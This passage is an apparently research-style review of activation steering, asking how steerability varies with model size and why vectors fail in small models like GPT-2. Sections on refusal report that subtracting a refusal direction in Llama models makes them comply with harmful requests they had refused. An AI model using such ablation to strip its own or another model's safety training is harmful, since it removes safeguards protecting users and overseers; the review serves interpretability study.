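But these are single-token concepts, not behaviours. Nobody can compute A_lin for agreeableness, because no single token is the agreeable answer to a prompt. The sentiment set comes closest, and it requires the model to produce the word "positive" or "negative". In Gemma-2-2B, sentiment had an A_lin of only 0.13, and steering raised the target probability by 0.019. Sentiment is hardly steerable by this measure, yet Tigges and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2's reviews steadily more negative by adding a vector at the first layer. Turner and colleagues got over 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations to mention weddings by adding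 a vector at layer 6 of 48. A vector can therefore change the character of a passage even when it is added at a layer where the logit lens would probably detect nothing.

Billa tested only one behaviour, refusal, using the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with about 1.2 billion parameters. Instead of A_lin, he measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests. Subtracting that direction at layer 13 of 16 made the model comply with requests it had refused, while subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. At four times the strength, the text became repetitive. So a model smaller than GPT-2-XL can have a steerable behavioural direction, at least after instruction tuning.

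### Refusal in Llama 2 Chat

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat in a short workshop paper, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. Each test item contained a dangerous request and two lettered replies, one refusing and one complying. They added or subtracted a refusal vector at every token position, tried each layer, and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. The best layer was about 40% of the way through the network at all three sizes.

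The largest change fell as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fit it with

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. For the three models, this gives

- 7B: 0.081 + 0.127 = 0.208
- 13B: 0.081 + 0.010 = 0.091
- 70B: 0.081 + 0.000 = 0.081

The effect more than halves between 7 and 13 billion parameters and then hardly changes, although the next model is over five times larger. The formula has three adjustable numbers, and a curve of this form can pass through any three steadily falling points, so the good fit is no evidence for an exponential decline. The formula also gives impossible values for small models. The effect is a change in probability, so it can't exceed 1, but the formula gives 2.36 for the smallest GPT-2 and more than 1 for every model below about 2.3 billion parameters.

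Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it, but this doesn't match the pattern very well. Llama 2 has 32, 40 and 80 layers at the three sizes, and the effect fell most between 32 and 40 layers and stayed almost level between 40 and 80.

Headroom, or how much further a model can move in the steered direction, is a more promising explanation. At every size, steering away from refusal had more effect than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, which they say had already pushed them most of the way towards refusing. Headroom could also explain the trend with size if larger chat models refuse more reliably to begin with. Even if a vector changed the difference between the two answers' scores by exactly 1 in every model, the change in probability would depend on the model's starting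 probability.

| Probability of refusing, unsteered | Steered towards refusal | Steered away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% (+23 points) | 27% (−23 points) |
| 90% | 96% (+6 points) | 77% (−13 points) |
| 99% | 99.6% (+0.6 points) | 97.3% (−1.7 points) |

The vector is equally strong in all three rows, but judged only by changes in probability, it seems to work far less well in the last model, and better downwards than upwards. Both patterns appear in Llama 2 Chat. This doesn't prove that headroom caused them, but comparing differences in scores instead of probabilities would be an easy way to check.

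### Steering towards English

*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) also found that smaller models benefited more from steering. It tested Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 3, 7 and 32 billion. Lim and colleagues made a difference-in-means vector from the same multiple-choice questions in English and in another language. They added this vector while the model answered new questions in the other language, so that it would process them more as it would in English.

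Adding the steering vector raised accuracy in Gemma 2B, most with a multiplier between 2 and 3. Larger models gained less. Lim and colleagues suggest that these models may already answer so well that they have little room to improve, or that representations may become less linear as models grow, making a fixed vector less effective.

The paper's analysis also suggests that steering may push a large model towards English without making it more accurate. The logit lens showed that the smaller models work mostly in an English-like form in their middle layers, whatever the language of the question. The larger ones stay closer to the question's own language and can retrieve what they know in that language. In Qwen 32B, steering seemed to make answers on two of the three tests more consistent with the English ones while lowering accuracy. If so, the vector worked in the sense that matters here,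 because it changed how the model answered, although a study that measured only accuracy would have counted this as a failure.

### Personality traits in Qwen2.5

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a size comparison for personality traits. The researchers induced high and low levels of each Big Five trait in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They found individual neurons that were more active on text high or low in a trait, then boosted some and suppressed others, instead of adding a vector to the residual stream.

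Chen and colleagues measured how steering affected scores on ability tests. The effect on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, stayed large at all sizes. The effect on two reasoning tests, BBH and GSM8K, peaked at 7 billion parameters and shrank sharply at 14 billion. They take this to mean that reasoning becomes more robust to personality as models grow.

The accuracy loss from steering may rise up to 7 billion parameters because the 0.5-billion-parameter model had little accuracy to lose. Without steering, it scored only 12% on BBH and 14% on GSM8K. A low starting score can't explain the smaller loss at 14 billion parameters, because that model started at 78% and 90%. It evidently kept its accuracy even though steering still changed its results on IFEval.

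It is less clear whether any of this reflects personality. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings raised the average IFEval score by 11 to 15 points and lowered the BBH score. High and low agreeableness changed each score in the same direction. Disturbing the neurons in a way unrelated to traits might have the same effect, which a control with randomly chosen neurons would test. The experiment also doesn't measure how agreeable each size of model became, which a comparison with GPT-2 would require.

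*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* applies one contrastive method to 26 persona datasets and 12 others in a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion) and Llama (3 and 8 billion). It measures steerability by the difference between the two answers' scores instead of a probability, which avoids the distortion near 0% and 100%. However, the published comparison doesn't show which size is more steerable. It covers how well the separation between the two sets of activations predicts steerability, which is about the same at both sizes: the correlations are 0.75 to 0.81 in the smaller models and 0.69 to 0.82 in the larger ones.

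No published experiment appears to vary only a model's size and measure how far a vector shifts a personality trait. Bhandari and colleagues found that agreeableness scores did not increase with model size, and Jeong's emotion vectors did not become steadily more distinct in larger models, but both studies compared models from different families.

### Differences between families

Differences between model families can be large enough to hide any effect of size. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the methods adds a difference-in-means vector for a behaviour, so the results apply to GPT-2 only indirectly.

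Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. For example, a prompt might give five English words, each followed by its opposite, and then a sixth word for the model to pair with its opposite. A task vector is the model's residual stream at one layer after it reads such examples. The experimenter substitutes this vector for the residual stream when the model reads a prompt without examples, then checks whether the model still gives the opposite. A function vector has a similar purpose, but it is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions.

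Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, and compared the results with the accuracy each model reached after five examples. With the default settings, the vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of combinations of model and task. Tuning the number of attention heads and the steering strength for each combination raised this to 52%. If a comparison of model sizes uses one setting throughout, poor tuning could therefore look like poor steerability.

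Task vectors reached the same 90% mark in 35% of combinations. They were more reliable in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors showed almost no such pattern. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, improved function vectors' average results and worsened task vectors'. Da Silva and colleagues also looked for an explanation in each model's number of layers, number of attention heads, width and vocabulary, and found none.

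The remaining method, DoLa, is meant to make a model's answers more truthful by changing its predictions based on the contrast between its last layer and an earlier one. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the score of the first-generation Llama with 7 billion parameters from 0.41 to 0.52, but lowered the score of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 from 0.63 to 0.46. DoLa's developers had reported results only for the first Llama family.

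Some large models also recover from steering partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 interrupted itself in 3.8% of replies with a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer while still being steered. Four smaller models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, did this in under 1% of replies. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

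This can't account for the refusal results in Llama 2. That test measured the probability of a single letter, so the model had no chance to revise its answer. Even in longer replies, 3.8% is too few to change an average much.

### Why the trends differ

The experiments ask different things of their models, and this probably explains much of the disagreement.

| Study | Models | Target of steering | Measure | As size increases |
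|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B, base | One-word answers | Probability of the target word | Higher than at 160M, but uneven |
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 7B to 70B | Refusal | Probability of the refusing answer | Falls, mostly before 13B |
| Lim and colleagues | Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, 2B to 32B, tuned | Processing in English | Accuracy in other languages | Falls |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 14B, tuned | Big Five traits | Accuracy on ability tests | Depends on the test |
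| Da Silva and colleagues | 14 families, 1.5B to 70B, base and tuned | Tasks learned from examples | Share of accuracy recovered | Depends on the method |

Differences in starting probability could push the Pythia and Llama 2 results in opposite directions. A small base model often gives the right word a very low probability. If that probability is 1%, a vector that adds 1 to the word's score raises it only to 2.7%. A large chat model that already refuses 99% of the time can increase its refusal rate by at most one percentage point. If steering is measured by the change in probability, it would look weakest in the smallest base models and the largest chat models, even if every vector had the same effect on the scores.

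Billa recommends checking the starting probability for this reason, though his own example is poor. He says steering towards "she" had little effect in Gemma because the word's probability was already about 0.4, but that leaves plenty of room for it to rise. He also gives the effect as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another, and if the larger figure is right, there is no small effect to explain.

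Steering strength is also hard to compare across model sizes. Billa added the full difference in means, Ali and colleagues scaled their vectors to an average length, and Lim and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 to compare sizes. None of these methods holds the vector's size constant relative to the model's residual stream. If the stream grows faster than the vector as models get larger, the larger models will seem harder to steer when they were only steered less strongly.

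*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) offers a way to compare steering across models, although the four it tests are similar in size, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj reports steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer. For each behaviour, he picks the setting with the strongest effect that lowers scores on each of three ability tests by no more than a set number of percentage points, then checks it on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still met both the behavioural and the ability requirement, compared with 72.7% for a limit of 3 points. Applied to several model sizes, this method would show how far each model can be steered for the same loss of ability, which is a fairer comparison than using the same multiplier for all of them.

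The choice of layer matters just as much. Layer 13 is about 40% of the way through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only 16% of the way through the 70-billion-parameter version. Ali and colleagues avoided this mismatch by trying every layer. Steering at the same fraction of the depth in every model can also miss an effect. Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris" in Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Steering at the middle layer had no effect in either model, but steering at a later layer made both place Big Ben in Paris.

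The two main results also come from models that differ in post-training. The Pythia models are base models, like GPT-2, while Llama 2 Chat was trained directly on refusal, the behaviour that Ali and colleagues steered. The strength of that training may have varied with model size, so a decline in steerability with size in Llama 2 Chat could come from the training and not appear in base models.

A larger model can have more steerable concepts and still respond less to steering on a given concept. Billa's figures may contain an example, if we assume that the concepts he labels steerable produced all of the average effect. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the average rise of 0.038 over 23 concepts would then come from 6 of them, or about 0.15 each. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average rise of 0.037 would come from 9 concepts, or about 0.09 each. The assumption is crude, and the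 160-million-parameter model doesn't fit a steady decline, since its rise would be only 0.05 per steerable concept.

The size ranges don't overlap either, since the Pythia series stops at 6.9 billion parameters and the Llama 2 series begins at 7 billion. Steerability could rise with size among small models and fall among large ones, but a single curve through both sets of results couldn't separate the effect of size from differences in model family, training and task.

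The Pythia results are the more relevant of the two for GPT-2. They suggest that a very small base model has some steerable concepts, but that steering has weaker effects than in larger models. None of these studies includes GPT-2, although its four sizes would suit this kind of comparison well. If GPT-2 behaves like Pythia, steering should improve most between the 124- and 355-million-parameter versions, which also take the least compute to test.

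## Why a readable direction may fail to steer a small model

The smallest Pythia model responded less to steering than the larger ones, but Billa's measurements don't explain why. The concept may align poorly with the output tokens. Other concepts may interfere with the direction, or the experimenter may have estimated it badly. The model may have been trained on too little text about the concept, its output may become incoherent before the concept appears, or it may be unable to produce the behaviour at all. These explanations predict different results for larger models, and there is little evidence for most of them below 1 billion parameters.

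### Interference between concepts

A residual stream with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more concepts than this must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks and suggested that real networks are, in a sense, noisy simulations of much larger ones in which nothing overlaps.

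Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write a model's state as a sum of feature directions. If u₁ is the direction of the first feature, with a length of 1, and f₁ is how strongly the feature is present, then reading the state h along u₁ gives

u₁·h = f₁ + f₂(u₁·u₂) + f₃(u₁·u₃) + …

The first term is the signal and the others are interference. In a stream of width D, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√D. If 100 other features are active at a strength of 1, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the total interference is typically √(100/D).

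| Width D | Typical cosine | Interference from 100 features | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (smallest GPT-2) | 0.036 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 1,600 (GPT-2-XL) | 0.025 | 0.25 | 2% |
| 4,096 (typical of 7B models) | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.07% |

The values in the last column depend on the assumptions that a reading above 0.5 counts as "present" and that the interference is normally distributed. By these figures, interference makes a concept harder, but not impossible, to read in the smallest GPT-2.

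Adding a·u₁ also changes the reading of every other feature the model can represent, including those absent from the current text. Each reading changes by the feature's overlap with u₁ multiplied by a. If there are 10,000 such features, the unwanted changes have a combined size of √(10,000/D) times the intended one, which is 3.6 times in the smallest GPT-2 and 1.6 times at a width of 4,096. Each unwanted change is small, and most may have little effect on later layers until a becomes large.

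These calculations assume the directions are random, but training can arrange them. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single number stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. Setting negative values to zero recovers the first feature exactly unless both are present, which seldom happens if both are rare. The best linear estimate explains only half the variance in each feature, however rare they are. A linear probe could therefore do badly on a concept that GPT-2's nonlinear layers recover well.

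Related concepts could make the interference worse. The contributions cancel only because their signs are random, but warmth, politeness and positive sentiment often occur together, and their directions may overlap positively. If all 100 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to 3.6 in the smallest GPT-2, far more than a signal of 1. However, a trained probe or a later layer can learn to discount the concepts that interfere most often.

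The number of active features may not stay at 100 either, because larger models probably represent more about each text. If that number grew in proportion to the width, interference would not fall.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlaps between output weight vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, in four model families. These included GPT-2 and Pythia, and model sizes ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/D, where D is the model's width, so doubling the width about halved it.

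This fits the calculation, but random vectors would show the same trend, so it reveals little about how training arranges the vectors. It also concerns tokens rather than behaviours. Liu and colleagues also found that the size-dependent part of a model's prediction error falls at nearly the same rate. Shi and colleagues consider the link plausible but the mechanism unproven.

If interference were the main obstacle, steering should improve gradually with width. Typical interference falls by only about 30% from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-2-XL, so that drop alone would be unlikely to make a vector that has no effect in the smaller model work perfectly in the larger one.

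### A badly estimated vector

A model can have a good direction for a concept while the experimenter's vector points somewhere else. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* looks for warning signs in the activations used to make the vector. The most successful was the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = |v|² / (V₊ + V₋)

where v is the difference-in-means vector and V₊ and V₋ are the variances within the two groups, added up over all coordinates. In the two-dimensional example at the start, v = (3,0) has a squared length of 9 and each group has a total variance of 1, so the SNR is 4.5.

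Across the 38 datasets and six models, SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer reduced this only to 0.74. Part of the correlation may come from vector length. The study measures steerability per multiple of the whole vector, so a longer vector gives a stronger push.

On the 26 persona datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. The SNR still correlated with steerability in those Llama models, at 0.70 and 0.65.

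The overall correlations were similar in the smaller and larger models, but on the persona datasets, the SNR predicted steerability better in the larger model of every family.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4B and 14B) | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama (3B and 8B) | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Only the Qwen difference is large. Something other than separation may matter more in smaller models, but these figures don't show that small models are harder to steer. The study gives no separate result for agreeableness.

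To find out why the SNR predicts steering, the researchers made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the target feature. They used five widths, including 768, and made a difference-in-means vector from 400 pairs in each run. Across 6,000 runs, the SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the vector matched the true direction. It correlated at −0.33 with the number of other active features and at −0.01 with the maximum overlap allowed between features. They conclude that steering depends more on finding the right direction than on how tightly the model packs its features.

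The 0.91 from the artificial test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers also varied the gap between the two groups, and a larger gap automatically raises both the SNR and the accuracy of the vector. The test involved no steering, so the evidence for a link to steering comes only from the correlations in real models.

### How many examples a vector needs

A simple calculation shows how much a noisy vector could matter in small experiments. Suppose each group has n independent examples, and the true difference between the groups is the direction we want. The random error in v then has an average squared length of (V₊ + V₋)/n. If S is the SNR calculated from the true difference, the cosine similarity between v and the true direction is about

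√(nS / (1 + nS))

| Examples per group | S = 0.01 | S = 0.05 | S = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Jeong used three passages for each emotion in GPT-2, and the hobbyist used 40 pairs for fear. Nobody has reported S for either experiment. Measuring it on so few examples would be misleading, because groups with no real difference still give an SNR of about 1/n with n examples in each group, or 0.33 with three. Carefully matched pairs should do better than the table suggests, because whatever the two texts share cancels out.

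In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat steering vectors made from small samples with one made from 500 pairs. On most of the 36 datasets he tested, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Datasets on which steering worked badly tended to need more pairs. GPT-2 may need even more, since Wu and Wei's probes needed far more labels in a 0.5-billion-parameter model than in a 72-billion-parameter one.

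### Behaviours without a single direction

More examples can't fix a steering vector if the behaviour has no consistent direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied this on the same model and datasets in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They compared each contrastive pair's difference with the steering vector for the whole dataset. Steering worked less well where these differences were scattered rather than aligned with the vector.

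Even so, steering changed about a third of test answers in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% on individual datasets, so an average effect can hide many failures.

Agreement between pairs should also be compared with the level expected by chance. If the differences from n pairs have equal length and point in unrelated directions, each still has a cosine similarity of about 1/√n with their average, because it is part of that average. This is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.58 for three. An experimenter with only a few pairs should check agreement on pairs that were not used to make the vector.

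Braun and colleagues also made vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Some included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some included worked examples, and some already contained the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no kind of prompt was clearly best for steering.

In the thesis, vectors computed from prompts with an instruction but no answer were very stable. On most datasets, the vector from 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs. These vectors still steered no better than the others, so random error can't have been their main problem. Braun concludes that one fixed direction is often a poor approximation of a behaviour.

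He also found that logistic probes could separate the two groups even where they overlapped along the steering vector. This could happen if the groups vary a lot in a direction that the steering vector partly shares, since a probe can learn to ignore that variation. However, he fitted and displayed each probe on the same 1,000 activations, each 4,096 numbers long, so the clean separation is no stronger evidence than it was for the 80 prompts discussed earlier.

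### Too little exposure in training

A small model may lack a usable direction because it saw too few examples of the concept. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this with factual relations such as countries and their capitals. They tried to replace the model's own computation with

o ≈ W·s + b

where s is the state at the subject ("France") and o is the final state from which the model predicts the answer ("Paris"). They estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples of each relation.

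They then used this approximation to edit the subject's state so that the model would give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The edit success rate is closer to a steering result than a probe score is, because an edit succeeds only if it changes what the model predicts.

The success of an edit depended strongly on how often the subject and answer had occurred together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82 in OLMo-7B. Over 90% of edits succeeded when the average count exceeded about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The same pattern held at early checkpoints, so success depended on the number of occurrences rather than on how far training had progressed.

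Smaller models may therefore need more examples to form a usable direction, but Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to establish this. In addition, GPT-J was trained on different text from the other models. All three models have at least 1 billion parameters.

If the result extended to GPT-2, it would matter most for rare concepts. A pair that occurs 4,000 times in 2 trillion tokens, about the size of OLMo's training text, would at the same rate occur only 20 times in 10 billion tokens, which is probably closer to the size of GPT-2's. Agreeableness is hardly rare, since people are often kind or unkind in stories and online arguments. But nobody knows how to count its occurrences. Merullo and colleagues studied only facts, partly because facts are much easier to count.

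All the Pythia models learned from the same text, so the number of examples could explain why steering was weaker in the smallest one only if smaller models need more examples. The toy model used by Liu and colleagues suggests one possible reason they might. In that model, the directions for common features overlapped little, while those for rare features overlapped more. A narrow model might therefore represent common concepts about as cleanly as a wide one, but rarer concepts with more overlap.

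Merullo and colleagues also tested whether OLMo-7B could match stars to their constellations. Given five examples in the prompt, it named the constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of linear edits to its answers worked. The star and constellation names had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. So the model could have learned the concept well enough to use it without having a linear direction that reliably changes its answers.

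### Text that breaks before the concept appears

Steering needs a strength that is high enough for the concept to show in the text but low enough to keep the text readable. In a fragile model, such a strength may not exist. The fear test on GPT-2 seems to be an example, because the text began to repeat itself before it clearly expressed fear.

Interference between features could make small models more fragile under steering. If a push of strength a causes an unwanted change of about a/√D in each feature, where D is the model's width, the strength a model can tolerate would grow with the square root of its width. It would be about 2.3 times higher at a width of 4,096 than at 768. The available evidence doesn't follow this pattern. In Jeong's tests, the 3-billion-parameter Llama broke down at a strength, relative to the residual stream, that GPT-2 tolerated. Strong steering also damages text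 in models with 7 billion parameters or more, so the problem isn't specific to small models.

An inaccurate vector can make a robust model look fragile. If random error is the only problem, each unit of push in the right direction comes with 1/√(nS) units in irrelevant directions, where n is the number of examples per group. With S = 0.05, that is 0.3 units for a vector made from 250 examples per group, 0.7 for 40 and 2.6 for three. An experimenter who raised the strength to make the concept appear would mostly add noise.

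Adding random vectors of the same length would help separate these cases. If they break the text at the same strength, the model has little tolerance for any added vector of that size. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be something specific to the steering vector, such as a concept it includes by accident.

### A behaviour the model can't produce

A steering vector can make a model more likely to do something it can already do, but it can't supply a missing skill. The smallest GPT-2 wrote nonsense in French with or without steering. Similarly, a model that can't keep a speaker's character consistent might become warmer in tone without acting more agreeably.

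If steering fails because the model lacks the competence to show the trait, it should start to work once the model can show the trait with help from an ordinary prompt. For GPT-2, that prompt could be a story opening in which the narrator has already been generous several times. A steering vector's failure is not surprising if GPT-2 can't continue the story with another generous act, but missing competence is a weaker explanation if it can.

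Results with facts support part of this account. In the fully trained OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues found that the success rate of edits and the accuracy with five examples in the prompt differed by 11 percentage points on average. But at one point during training, edits to a food's national origin worked 65% of the time, while accuracy was 42%. A usable direction can therefore form before a model can do the task reliably, so weak performance alone doesn't rule out steering.

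### Evidence below 1 billion parameters

Steering experiments on a model this small have directly tested only one of these explanations, fragility. The evidence for interference and poor estimation at this size comes from token vectors and probes. For personality traits, training exposure and missing competence remain conjectures.

| Explanation | Expected change as models grow | Evidence below 1 billion parameters |
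|---|---|---|
| Interference | Gradual improvement with width, unless more features become active | Token vectors overlap more in narrower models, but nobody has measured this for behaviours |
| Badly estimated vector | The same pairs give a better vector if the concept separates more clearly | Probes need more labels in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Too little exposure | Improvement with more text, and perhaps with size as well | None |
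| Fragile text | A wider range of usable strengths | Two tests on the smallest GPT-2, which disagree |
| Missing competence | Steering starts to work when prompting does | The smallest GPT-2 can't write French, but nobody has tested a trait |

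## What success or failure at steering shows about a model

A vector can make GPT-2 write more agreeably even if GPT-2 doesn't use that direction when it writes agreeable text without steering, and a vector can have no effect even if GPT-2 does have such a direction. Experiments on larger models show how either result can mislead, and which further tests would make it more informative.

### Steering without recreating the usual state

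*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) begins with an edit that clearly changes what a model computes with. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down its position after each one. The position included one bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal record of this bit but left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model then applied the next move to the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after edits in random directions. When the next move was different, the answer changed to match, so the edit had given the model a new position to compute from and not just a particular answer.

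They then tested ordinary steering with function vectors, which combine the average outputs of selected attention heads. They used one vector for putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and another for translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples whose answers had been shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They measured how much each intervention raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

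In the table, "natural change" means the difference between the model's state with correct examples and its state with shuffled ones, at the layer where the vector goes in. A score of 1 equals the improvement from replacing the last token's state with its state with correct examples, at that layer and all later layers.

| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state at all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
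| Correct state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Prompt's own natural change, at the steering vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, at the same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Vector for a different task, at the same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, at the same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

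At full strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled down to the natural length, it had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that a vector can steer a model without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer, though they don't claim to know what the vector does instead. They add that the model could represent the task at other positions or build that representation in later layers.

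The choice of layer probably exaggerates the mismatch. The researchers took the vectors from attention heads in later layers than the ones where they added them. At the earlier layers, the last token may hold little information about the task. If so, we should expect a small natural change there.

Comparing the steering vector with other vectors of the same length shows whether its direction matters or only its length. In Llama, only the steering vector worked. In Qwen, three other vectors did about as well. Two came from the same task, so their success is not surprising, but the third was for a different task and still scored 0.665. This may be because each wrong answer was the right answer to a different question in the same task, so any vector that made Qwen rely more on the verb in front of it could have helped. Since each model had a different task, these results don't show that Llama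 responds more selectively than Qwen in general.

In Qwen, the steering vector easily beat a random vector but did no better than a vector for another task, so a random vector alone would have been too weak a control. The random vectors that Turner and colleagues tried in GPT-2-XL have the same weakness, because they can't show whether an effect is specific to the intended behaviour. For an agreeableness vector, better controls would be vectors of the same length for politeness, formality or cheerful scenery.

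Control vectors also need as much tuning as the vector being tested. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested language vectors on maths problems in 12 languages. Accuracy averaged 65.9% with the vector for the problem's own language and 62.4% with random vectors of the same length, tuned in the same way. A comparison with the unsteered model alone could not separate the language vector's effect from any gain that came from trying many settings.

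The natural-scale test also applies to GPT-2 experiments. At a strength of 1, a difference-in-means vector is never longer than the average distance between the activations of the paired prompts that produced it. The wedding vector in GPT-2-XL worked at a strength of 1, whereas the anger demonstration used 10, so the wedding result is better evidence about how the model normally represents a concept.

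Even a vector that passes these tests can have the wrong label. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a difference-in-means vector separated questions that a model would fail to answer correctly from those it would get right. But the three models tested declined to answer 68 to 92% of the questions in the first group. The vector therefore mainly separated declining from answering correctly, and is less informative about wrong answers.

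### How reliable steering is in larger models

Braun was following up earlier evidence that steering can backfire on some prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They measured each question's steerability from the gap between the two answers' scores. In several sets, steering shifted this gap in the wrong direction for almost half the questions.

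The answer format explained part of this. Vectors often worked better when "Yes" stood for the behaviour than when "No" did, or the reverse, even though the researchers had balanced the two. Suppose a vector raises the score of the agreeable answer by 0.3 and also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The agreeable answer then gains 1.3 when it is "Yes" and loses 0.7 relative to "Yes" when it is "No". The average effect is still +0.3, but half the answers become less agreeable.

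Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. If so, when steering fails on a set of agreeableness questions in GPT-2, the cause may be the questions rather than the model's size, and trying the same questions in a larger model would help show which. But both of their models were chat models with at least 7 billion parameters, and all their questions used similar formats, so the pattern may not extend to GPT-2.

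Adding new instructions to the prompt usually didn't stop the steering vectors from working, but they worked less well on average. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. A language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

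score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A reply that mentions the concept constantly but makes no sense therefore scores nothing.

They also tested how well each method detected the concept in text. The detection score below is the chance that the method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 0 to 2 |
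|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference-in-means vectors were among the best at detecting concepts but steered much less well than a prompt. Probe weights detected concepts equally well but steered even worse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports a similar difference between detection and steering after testing directions between these two kinds of vector. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was.

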